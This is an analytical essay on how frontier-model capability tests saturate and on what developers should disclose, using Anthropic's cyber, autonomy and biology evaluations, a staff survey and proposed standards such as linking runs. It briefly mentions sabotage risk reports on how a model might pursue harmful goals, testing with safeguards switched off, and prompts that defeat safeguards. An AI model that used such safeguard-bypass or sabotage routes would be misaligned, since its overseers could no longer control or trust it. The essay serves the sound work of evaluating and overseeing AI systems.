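Removing the two best bugs raised Sonnet 4.6's score from 4.4% to 12.0%, which Anthropic did not expect. The change is too large to attribute to chance if the attempts are independent. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 could recognize those two bugs but not develop them, and that it explored the others more thoroughly once those two were gone. A few transcripts are thin evidence for that explanation, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a harder version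 of a test will lower every model's score.

The Firefox test still separated models whose CyberGym scores had moved closer together. R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5* lists CyberGym scores of 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 78.8% for Opus 4.8, a gap of about four points. On the Firefox test with safeguards off, Mythos Preview fully succeeded on 70.8% of targets and Opus 4.8 on 8.8%.

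CyberGym's ceiling is probably not the main reason for this contrast, because the gap is much smaller there even when measured in odds of success, which differ by a factor of 1.3 on CyberGym and about 25 on Firefox. The tests also measure different skills. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce a flaw from a description, while the Firefox test measures whether it can turn a crash into control of a program. Opus 4.8 had nearly caught up on CyberGym but was far behind on Firefox, so a safety assessor who had only the CyberGym scores would have badly underestimated the difference between the models.

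### CVE Rediscovery and a reported tie

By November 2026, Anthropic was comparing newer models on CVE Rediscovery, which covers 1,829 software vulnerabilities that were already public. (CVE is a public catalog of such flaws.) Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and that Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, found 81.3%. InfoCity's *Тысяча ИИ-агентов и новая ОС* (2026) adds that Mythos 5.2 found 14.4% more than Mythos 5.1, which implies that Mythos 5.1 found about 78.3%.

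| | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | About 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| Missed | About 21.7% | 18.7% | 10.4% |
| Odds of finding a vulnerability | 3.6 | 4.3 | 8.6 |

Mythos 5.2 found about 150 more vulnerabilities than Opus 5.5, a gain of 8.3 percentage points. This raised the number found by 10% and cut the number missed by 44%, from about 340 to 190. The 10% rise looks modest because Opus 5.5 had already found four fifths of the vulnerabilities, so a perfect model could have found only 23% more. For someone defending a system, the number of vulnerabilities still unfound is usually more important than the number found.

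The gap is about seven times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Contamination is a more serious concern, because the vulnerabilities are public and a newer model may have read about some of them in training. Comparing the models only on vulnerabilities that became public after both models' training data ended would avoid this.

There is some evidence from unpublished flaws. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many bugs as Mythos 5.1 in successive scans of Firefox, even though each earlier round had left fewer and subtler bugs. That would be a larger improvement than the benchmark's 14.4%, which would make sense if many of the benchmark's items were easy for both models. But this is a customer's statement in a product launch, it gives no counts, and the scans may have differed in length or in the code they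 covered.

Anthropic also reportedly found that Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 performed about equally in other cybersecurity testing. InfoCity says this result came from the company's internal evaluations in general, while Astera's *Anthropic представила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2* says it came from one additional evaluation. Neither outlet names a test or gives the scores, number of attempts, token budget or state of the safeguards.

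Without those details, nobody can tell whether a ceiling caused the tie. A ceiling would be the likely explanation if both models scored close to 100%, as Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview did on Cybench. It would be less likely on a test such as ExploitGym. R&D World reports that Mythos Preview produced the intended result on only 157 of 898 ExploitGym items in an earlier comparison, though later models may score much closer to the maximum. In September, two months before the reported tie, Anthropic listed ExploitGym and Firefox 147 among the tests on which Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5, so at least some of its tests could still separate strong models then.

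The two models could also be equally good at one cybersecurity skill and unequal at another. CVE Rediscovery measures how well a model finds flaws, and Opus 4.8's results show that this skill can differ greatly from skill at developing exploits for them. The reported tie therefore doesn't justify dismissing the gap on CVE Rediscovery, and it is weak evidence that the models are equal at other skills.

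### Ruling a capability out and detecting it

A driving examiner can give a learner a written test on road signs. If the learner fails, the examiner has found out with little effort that she is not ready to drive alone. If she passes, she may still be unable to park or merge into traffic, so the examiner has to ride with her to find out whether she can drive.

Safety assessors can rule out a capability if a model fails a task that any model with the capability could do, but to detect the capability, they need a task that only a model with it could do. Rule-out tests are usually shorter and cheaper, but they stop working when ordinary progress lets every new model pass.

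Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability, and a model with that capability would pass a test 99% of the time. If 30% of models without the capability also pass, a failure lowers the probability to about 0.2% and a pass raises it to 27%. Once 95% of models without the capability pass, a pass leaves the probability at about 10%.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, its policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic used small research and programming tasks to rule out this capability, reasoning that a model that failed most of them could not do the job. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated autonomy tests, so they no longer provided useful evidence for ruling the capability out.

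| Test | Threshold | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled-down research projects | 0.6 | 0.612 |
| Making a small language model train faster | 4 times | 34 times |
| Making a low-level program run faster | 100 times | 190 times at best, with a mean above 100 |
| 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified | More than 22.5 solved | 21.2 solved |
| Writing a compiler, complex checks | 90% | 65.8% |

Here Anthropic used "saturated" in yet another sense, to mean that results no longer fell short of the threshold. The research projects score was still far from the maximum, and a speedup has no fixed maximum. Such a test can still show which of two models is better, so Anthropic could have kept it as a measure of progress after it stopped being useful as a rule-out test. Instead, Anthropic planned to discontinue the suite that included the speedup tests.

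Two results in the table remained below their thresholds, but neither is strong evidence that the capability was absent. Opus 4.6 missed the coding threshold by about one task. If three of the 45 tasks had faulty checks that no correct solution could pass, it would have solved just over half of the valid ones. It scored well below the threshold on the compiler task, but Anthropic estimated that the task would take a human 40 hours, and many entry-level researchers might fail it too. If they would, the model's failure doesn't show that it can't do their job.

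A rule-out test also requires the tester to give the model good conditions. With an experimental harness, Opus 4.6 made the low-level program run 427 times faster, more than double its best speedup with the standard harness. Anthropic equated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work, a mark the model passed only with the experimental harness.

Anthropic classed the influence-campaign test of Mythos 5.1 as inconclusive. The model did too well for Anthropic to rule out the ability, but its success with simulated people did not establish that it could persuade real ones.

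### What replaced the autonomy tests

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff. It asked them whether three months of improvements to the model's tools could make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had answered yes. It reports that each of them either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection, so in the final count none of the 16 answered yes.

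Anthropic followed up with the five because several of them had given other answers that seemed to conflict with their yes. But it describes no similar check on the eleven who said no. Some of them may also have misunderstood the question, and rechecking just the yes answers could only move the count toward release. The respondents were also judging their own employer's product.

The survey's standard also became looser between the two models. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic surveyed 18 staff, recruited mainly from the heaviest users of its coding tool, and set two conditions for a rule-out. Fewer than half had to believe that the model could completely automate a junior researcher, and their median estimate of the productivity gain had to be below threefold. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic improved the survey by choosing a more varied group of staff, but it set no threshold in advance.

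The survey provided information that the automated tests did not. Staff reported that Opus 4.6 struggled to manage week-long tasks with ordinary ambiguity, revise its plans, and keep track of large bodies of code. Short tasks with clear answers rarely expose these weaknesses. Anthropic called the case for ruling out the capability "more tenuous than for any previous model" and placed Opus 4.6 in a gray zone.

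Anthropic was unsure whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, so it prepared a Sabotage Risk Report, which examines how the model might pursue harmful goals and what would stop it. The policy required this kind of report only for models above the threshold, and Opus 4.6 already had the level of security required for such models. A wrong answer about the threshold therefore matters less in practice, although how much less depends on the quality of the risk report.

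### The dispute over Anthropic's thresholds

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks judgment has largely replaced measurement in Anthropic's risk decisions, and he calls its assessments of marginal risk "a function of vibes". In his account, Anthropic collects a lot of data, sees that the new model is moderately more capable, and then decides whether it has crossed a threshold. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions. He agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not cross CB-2, the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, and tentatively accepts Anthropic's view that the risk from misalignment is low, but he disagrees with its decision on automated AI research.

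The biology evidence supports Mowshowitz's general complaint, even though the tests there were not saturated. In one exercise, graders estimated how long people would need to reproduce participants' reports without the model's help. The estimate was 15 working days for Mythos 5.2 and 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These measures leave plenty of room for higher results, and they show a difference between the models. Mowshowitz wants a statement of which higher number would have triggered the threshold. Harder tests would not provide one, since a developer can always describe the next increase as moderate too.

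Anthropic gave its fullest defense of relying on judgment when it released Mythos Preview in April. The most important factor in its decision was that staff had used the model extensively in their daily work, and it did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. Anthropic acknowledged that it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model, and that outsiders would find the basis for it hard to examine. The model did very well on the well-defined tasks that make good formal tests, so the remaining evidence came from work that is difficult to score, and outsiders must trust Anthropic's account of that work.

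The argument then turned on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The company's internal capability index had begun to rise faster with Mythos Preview, and Anthropic considered whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. It gave four reasons for thinking that it had not:

- Interviews with the people involved traced the gains to human research that had little help from AI.
- The index reflected the work that went into building Mythos Preview, and so the help of earlier models.
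- Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also depends on computing power, and Anthropic calculated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large.
- Several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution by itself shrank when Anthropic followed them up.

The interviews would be the most direct evidence, but Anthropic says it can't publish the details, and outside reviewers received only some of them. The third reason is easier to check for consistency. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity and a fortyfold gain would double it, a fourfold gain would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, which is well below the threshold. That result depends entirely on Anthropic's estimate of how productivity turns into progress. The second reason both supports and weakens the company's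 case. An index that shows only what earlier models contributed can't establish that the new model falls below the threshold, because its effect on research will appear only in its successors.

METR's outside estimates have become harder to reconcile with a comfortable margin below Anthropic's threshold. In September, Anthropic described METR's findings on Mythos 5.1 as consistent with its own assessment. METR published its next report on 5 November, and Mythos 5.2 was Anthropic's first release after it, as Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) notes. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was wrong not to declare the threshold met a few days after that report.

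METR estimated that progress had sped up about 1.9 times, with a range of 1.3 to 3. If the threshold is still a doubling, that estimate does not show whether Anthropic has passed it. Mowshowitz is right that such a result cannot rule the capability out, but it does not establish the capability either. The doubling that Anthropic considered in April had to come from AI, and more computing power or better human ideas could explain part of the faster progress. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether an inconclusive test should trigger the threshold. It would under a policy that requires proof of safety, but not under one that requires proof of danger.

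Help Net Security reports that, while training Mythos 5.2, Anthropic limited gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as optimizing low-level code for AI chips, and that the company says performance in those skills is roughly on par with Opus 5.5. No benchmark score required these limits. Anthropic intended the tie with the earlier model, and to confirm it, the company needs tests with enough room to show a gain if the limits had failed. Anthropic says that related abilities such as programming were unaffected, so the model could still speed up research in other ways.

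Anthropic has sometimes used its judgment to be more cautious than a formal threshold would have required, as when it withheld Mythos Preview from general release. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 had equal Cybench scores, so under a rule that compared those scores, Mythos Preview could have had the same general release as Opus 4.6.

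## What developers should disclose about their tests

Anthropic scored Opus 4.6 again on the corrected Cybench exercises, so readers could follow the results from one system card to the next. Many published comparisons don't include a repeated score that links old results to new ones. *EvalCards* (2025), which proposes a standard summary of evaluation results, drew up samples for three popular models and found it difficult to gather consistent details. Developers could prevent most errors in comparing successive models by disclosing eight things about each test and rerunning the older model when the test condition changes.

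### Eight disclosures and the errors they prevent

| What the developer states | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Item set and version, and how it chose any subset | Readers mistake a corrected or shortened test for a better or worse model |
| Number of attempts and how it combined them | Readers take one success in 30 attempts for success on the first |
| Tools, hints and harness | Readers credit the model with what the software or the tester supplied |
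| Limits on time and tokens, and the effort setting | Readers take an interrupted run for a lack of ability |
| Safeguards on or off, and the number of blocked tasks | Readers count refusals as failures, or a fallback model's answers as the new model's own |
| Error bars and an estimated ceiling | Readers take chance for progress, or faulty items for room to improve |
| Results under every condition tried | Readers take the most favorable of several comparisons for the only one |
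| What a tie cannot show | Readers accept a test that could not have found a difference as evidence that there is none |

The seventh disclosure may be the hardest for developers to provide, because testers normally adjust prompts and settings before the final run. These adjustments are legitimate, since a badly prompted model scores below its capability, but they distort the result when testers make them on the same items they use for the published score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The network, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, advises outside testers to split the items into three separate sets: two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning the settings, and the remaining 20–30% for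 calculating the final score.

The network describes these shares as a rule of thumb, and on a short benchmark they make the final score less precise. If a tester keeps 50 of 200 items for the final score, the standard error at a score of 90% doubles from 2.1 to 4.2 percentage points. This avoids one bias but may leave the tester unable to tell two successive models apart. A developer who tunes on the whole benchmark should therefore say so and list the discarded settings with their scores.

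The last disclosure needs only one sentence, such as "This test would probably have missed a difference of less than four points." Four points is roughly right for two models that score about 95% on 500 independent items. A developer can calculate this figure before running the test, when it does not yet know whether a tie would support its claims.

### Linking runs

Suppose a developer tests its models on 500 programming tasks. It gave the older model 100,000 tokens per task and a plain harness. It gives the newer model a million tokens per task and a harness that keeps notes between steps. In its launch announcement, the developer says the score rose from 82% to 96%.

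A linking run tests both models under both conditions, which adds the two results that the announcement left out.

| | Old condition | New condition | Gain from the new condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 82% | 95% | 13 points |
| Newer model | 91% | 96% | 5 points |
| Newer model's lead | 9 points | 1 point | |

Scores in the same row come from the same model, and scores in the same column come from the same test condition, so the bottom row gives the newer model's lead under each condition. The announcement compares the top left score with the bottom right one, which differ in both model and condition. The 14-point difference between them is not the newer model's lead under either condition.

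The 14 points also have no single correct split between the model and the condition. If the condition changes first, it adds 13 points and the new model adds one. If the model changes first, it adds nine points and the new condition adds five. Both calculations are correct, so the developer should report the new model's lead under each condition rather than choose the split it prefers.

A reader who has only the diagonal scores cannot work out the other two. All of the following cases fit an announcement of 82% and 96%.

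| Possible case | Older model, new condition | Newer model, old condition | Lead, old condition | Lead, new condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The condition makes no difference | 82% | 96% | 14 points | 14 points |
| The models are equally good | 96% | 82% | 0 | 0 |
| The example above | 95% | 91% | 9 points | 1 point |
| The newer model is worse | 97% | 78% | −4 points | −1 point |

If the developer had instead made the test stricter for the newer model, it would have published a score of 95% for the older model under the generous condition and 91% for the newer one under the strict condition. The newer model, though better, would have appeared to be four percentage points worse.

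The developer could also use the same results to make a misleading safety argument. Under the new condition, the newer model leads by one point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.6), so the developer could truthfully report no significant difference. Under the old condition, it leads by nine points (95% interval 4.8 to 13.2). Both intervals treat the two scores as independent. The newer model's odds of success are 2.2 times the older model's under the old condition and 1.3 times under the new one. The interval for the second ratio runs from 0.7 to 2.3, so the new result is compatible with the same advantage in odds that the old condition revealed.

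Neither condition is automatically the right one. The older model may just need more tokens. If so, the newer model helps someone on a small budget a lot, but adds little for someone who can pay for a million tokens per task. Because the developer changed the harness and the token budget together, the four results show only the combined effect. To separate the two effects, the developer would need to test a third condition, such as the plain harness with a million tokens.

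The linking run must use the same version of the items and the same scoring for all four results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly says that scoring should always be comparable, but that testers may adapt prompts and settings to each model if they want its best performance. It also warns that companies serving the same model may offer different context lengths or run it at lower numerical precision. A developer can therefore safely reuse an old score only if the items, scoring and served model are unchanged. Otherwise, it should repeat that run too.

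For the example, a sufficient disclosure could read as follows:

> We ran both models once on the same 500 tasks (version 2.1), at maximum effort, with safeguards off and without hints or web access. With the plain harness and 100,000 tokens, the older model scored 82% and the newer 91%, a lead of 9 points (95% interval: 5 to 13). With the note-keeping harness and one million tokens, they scored 95% and 96%, a lead of 1 point (−2 to 4). We tried no other conditions. At least 15 tasks can reject correct solutions, so the highest achievable score is probably about 97%, and the near-tie does not show that the models are equally capable. The rise from 82% to 96% reflects changes in both the model and the test conditions.

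### What existing guidance asks for

The most detailed existing standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies before setting out its 28 reporting criteria. A report earns one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each it partly meets. The information has to be in the report itself, so details that appear only in the benchmark's original paper earn no credit. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a clear account of a poor test can get full marks.

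The table compares STREAM with the network's guidance and with the recommendations of the ICML study on saturation.

| Disclosure | McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Akhtar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items and version | Number of items, choice of subset | Version number for each evaluation | Rules for revising and retiring benchmarks |
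| Attempts | Number of runs, sampling strategy | Metric and method of combining attempts | Not covered |
| Tools, hints, harness | Covered in detail | Prompts and settings, but tests of agents are outside its scope | Not covered |
| Time, tokens, effort | Resource limits | Effort setting | Not covered |
| Safeguards | On or off, and attempts to bypass them | On or off, and the reason | Not covered |
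| Uncertainty and ceiling | Error bars | Error bars, and a check for saturation when choosing tests | Error bars, and the spread among top models |
| Every condition tried | Major safety-relevant variations | Record of settings tried and discarded | Not covered |
| Meaning of a tie | Scores that would rule a capability in or out | Interpretation is outside its scope | No claim of progress from gaps within the noise |
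| Linking run | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

One criterion in STREAM comes close to asking for a linking run. If a developer tested only an earlier version of the model it released, McCaslin and colleagues ask it to estimate the difference in capability. In a footnote, they suggest running both versions on an unsaturated benchmark, but they also accept a brief written description. The criterion covers two versions of one model rather than a model and its predecessor.

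STREAM's rule on alternative conditions has a larger gap. Under it, developers should report the results of major variations, such as different safeguards or tools, or state that they tried none. But varying only the sampling strategy, for instance by taking the best of several answers, typically does not satisfy the rule. Developers should report these variations too, because changing the number of attempts can turn a 30-point difference between two models into a tie. In STREAM's own example of good reporting, an invented model scores 52.6% with extra scaffolding (software that guides its work) and 63.7% after the tester both raises the resource limit and switches to the best of five answers. The reader cannot tell how much each change contributed to the 11-point gain.

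Akhtar and colleagues ask the people who build benchmarks and leaderboards for more precise tests, regular updates to the items, error bars alongside top scores, and criteria, set in advance, for retiring a benchmark. In their slides on the study, they also warn that when governments write fixed lists of benchmarks into their rules, a saturated test on the list can create false confidence that a question about a capability is settled. Regular updates delay saturation, but each one changes the item set, so a developer who follows this advice needs linking runs more often than one who keeps an old test.

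None of these three documents is binding, and neither is NIST's January 2026 draft on automated benchmark evaluations, which the network's guidance builds on. The NIST draft's three parts cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results. In a separate draft on AI documentation, NIST explains that even the word "shall" only defines what an organization must do if it chooses to claim conformity.

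The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Developers can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the law. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the Code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means that the results should reflect the ability tested rather than a flaw in the setup, carry over to real conditions, and be repeatable by others.

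The announced rise from 82% to 96% would probably not meet the first of those requirements as evidence of a better model, because the new harness could explain the whole rise. But a duty to run valid evaluations does not by itself require developers to publish a linking run or a list of discarded settings. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for reporting the context of evaluations, found that most existing regulations and frameworks lacked guidance on rigorous reporting.

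### Changelogs and version numbers

Anthropic corrected BrowseComp scores in the changelog of its Opus 4.6 system card, and corrected its descriptions of test conditions in the changelogs for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Publishing such corrections is good practice, because replacing the document without comment would leave readers with two conflicting versions and no explanation. Even small corrections can affect comparisons between models. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were only 3.2 points apart on BrowseComp, so a one-point change in either score would alter the apparent gain by almost a third.

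A changelog entry is most useful if it gives the old and new values, the date, the reason, and whether the developer recalculated the other models' scores in the same table. If a developer corrects a grading error for only one model, the correction creates a false difference between that model's score and the others.

Version numbers help readers notice such changes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends numbering evaluations like software, with the first number for significant changes in design, the second for additions and adjustments, and the third for bug fixes. Even a change in the last number can affect a comparison. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1.1 of its Intelligence Index, a patch that upgraded the models grading the answers and updated a test of banking tasks. The company reported slightly higher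 scores and largely unchanged rankings. Opus 5's score rose from 61 in July to 63. If the new grading caused that rise, a successor tested only on the patched version would appear two points better than it was.

A larger revision makes the mistake easier to spot. The top score fell from 73 to 50 when Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*, and few readers would conclude that the best models had become that much worse. People who republish scores can guard against both errors by recording the index version with each score. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* gives the date he collected the scores, and his software checks the exact model and index version before updating them.

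Artificial Analysis's published methods for version 5.0 include a table that lists the number of items in each of the nine evaluations, the number of repeats (from one to five), the scoring rule, whether the model may use tools, and whether the test is private. These details cover much of what a reader needs to interpret a comparison, but the table omits the estimated ceiling, so a reader cannot tell how many of the remaining points a better model could gain.

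### Dropped benchmarks

Developers have good reason to stop reporting a saturated benchmark, since readers learn almost nothing from another score of 98%. But if developers drop it without saying so, readers cannot tell whether they are hiding a poor result. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) encountered this problem when comparing Indian models with four leading models from the United States and China. The Indian model Sarvam-105B had published scores of 90.6% on MMLU and 98.6% on Math-500, but the paper found no published score on either test for any of the four leading models.

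Agarwal and Jain regard the missing scores as consistent with saturation, the most likely explanation for tests this old. But they caution that "not reported" can mean that the developer didn't run the test, ran it without publishing the score, left the score out for strategic reasons, or considered the test irrelevant. The public record is the same in each case, so readers couldn't tell from a missing Math-500 score whether one of the four models had become worse at school mathematics than its predecessor.

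Artificial Analysis has been more open about dropping tests. Version 4.0 of its index removed MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and the programming test LiveCodeBench, as VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports. AI companies had long cited all three in their marketing. In version 4.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench because of saturation, but promised to keep running it on new models and publishing the results, so readers can still see whether a new model does worse on it than earlier ones. The announcement would have been stronger with the top models' scores or a threshold for removal, because whether a test "no longer distinguishes frontier models sufficiently" is left to the company's judgment.

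A developer that drops a benchmark needs to publish only its recent models' last scores, the reason for stopping and the name of the replacement. Ideally, it would run both the old and new benchmarks for one generation of models so that readers could see whether the ranking changes.

### Cost, misuse and the choice of harder tests

The cost of rerunning old models depends heavily on the test. Artificial Analysis calculated in June 2026 that an average task in its index cost $1.78 with Opus 4.8 and $3.25 with Fable 5. At those prices, the two additional runs in the invented example would cost about $2,500, which is very little for a company that trains such models. A smaller linking run may also be enough. With a random half of the 500 tasks, the developer would still detect the nine-point lead under the old condition about 84% of the time.

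The objection is stronger for tests that need weeks of expert grading or human participants, and for outside testers with small budgets. It is probably one reason STREAM does not call for linking runs, since McCaslin and colleagues wanted a standard that added little effort to a rigorous evaluation. A developer who lacks the resources to repeat a test can still state that the conditions differed and avoid presenting the difference in scores as a gain.

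Publishing a full account of dangerous-capability tests raises the risk of misuse, because it could include questions about weapons or methods for getting around a model's safeguards. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the model's developer. McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer leave sensitive details out of its public report if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government safety institute, and that party confirms this in the report.

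Most of the eight disclosures would not help an attacker. The number of items and attempts, the error bars and the four scores of a linking run contain no weapons knowledge. The developer can describe in general terms a prompt that defeats the safeguards and withhold the wording. But some test conditions are sensitive. If a model can carry out an attack only with a particular harness, a detailed description of that harness could help criminals, so the public may have to rely on an outside body's statement. How far the public can trust that statement depends on who made it and what they saw. *Audit Cards* found that most evaluation reports omitted the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and their level of access to the model.

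The freedom to choose harder tests also lets developers exaggerate gains. A company can try several harder benchmarks, publish only the result that shows its new model's largest lead, and explain that the old test was saturated. It can also build a hard subset from questions the older model failed, which exaggerates the newer model's lead even if the company does not intend to mislead. Linking runs do not prevent either practice, because all four scores can be accurate even when the developer chose the test for its result.

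Banning changes would be worse, because developers would have to compare models on tests that can no longer distinguish between them. Developers can limit the problem by naming the new test, the conditions and the main comparison before they see any results. The network recommends this preregistration and wants outside testers to complete it before they start working with the model. A developer has usually used its own model for months by then and may already know where it does well. Preregistration is therefore more convincing when an outside body chooses the test items or holds some of them back, as ISED suggests for detecting contamination.

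Documentation also lets readers judge whether a harder test is fair. McCaslin and colleagues accept that changes such as OpenAI's switch to open answers in ProtocolQA can make a test more valuable, but point out that outsiders can't follow these changes unless the developer documents them well. Developers should also have to justify keeping an easy test in a safety assessment, because scores near the maximum can hide a capability gain.
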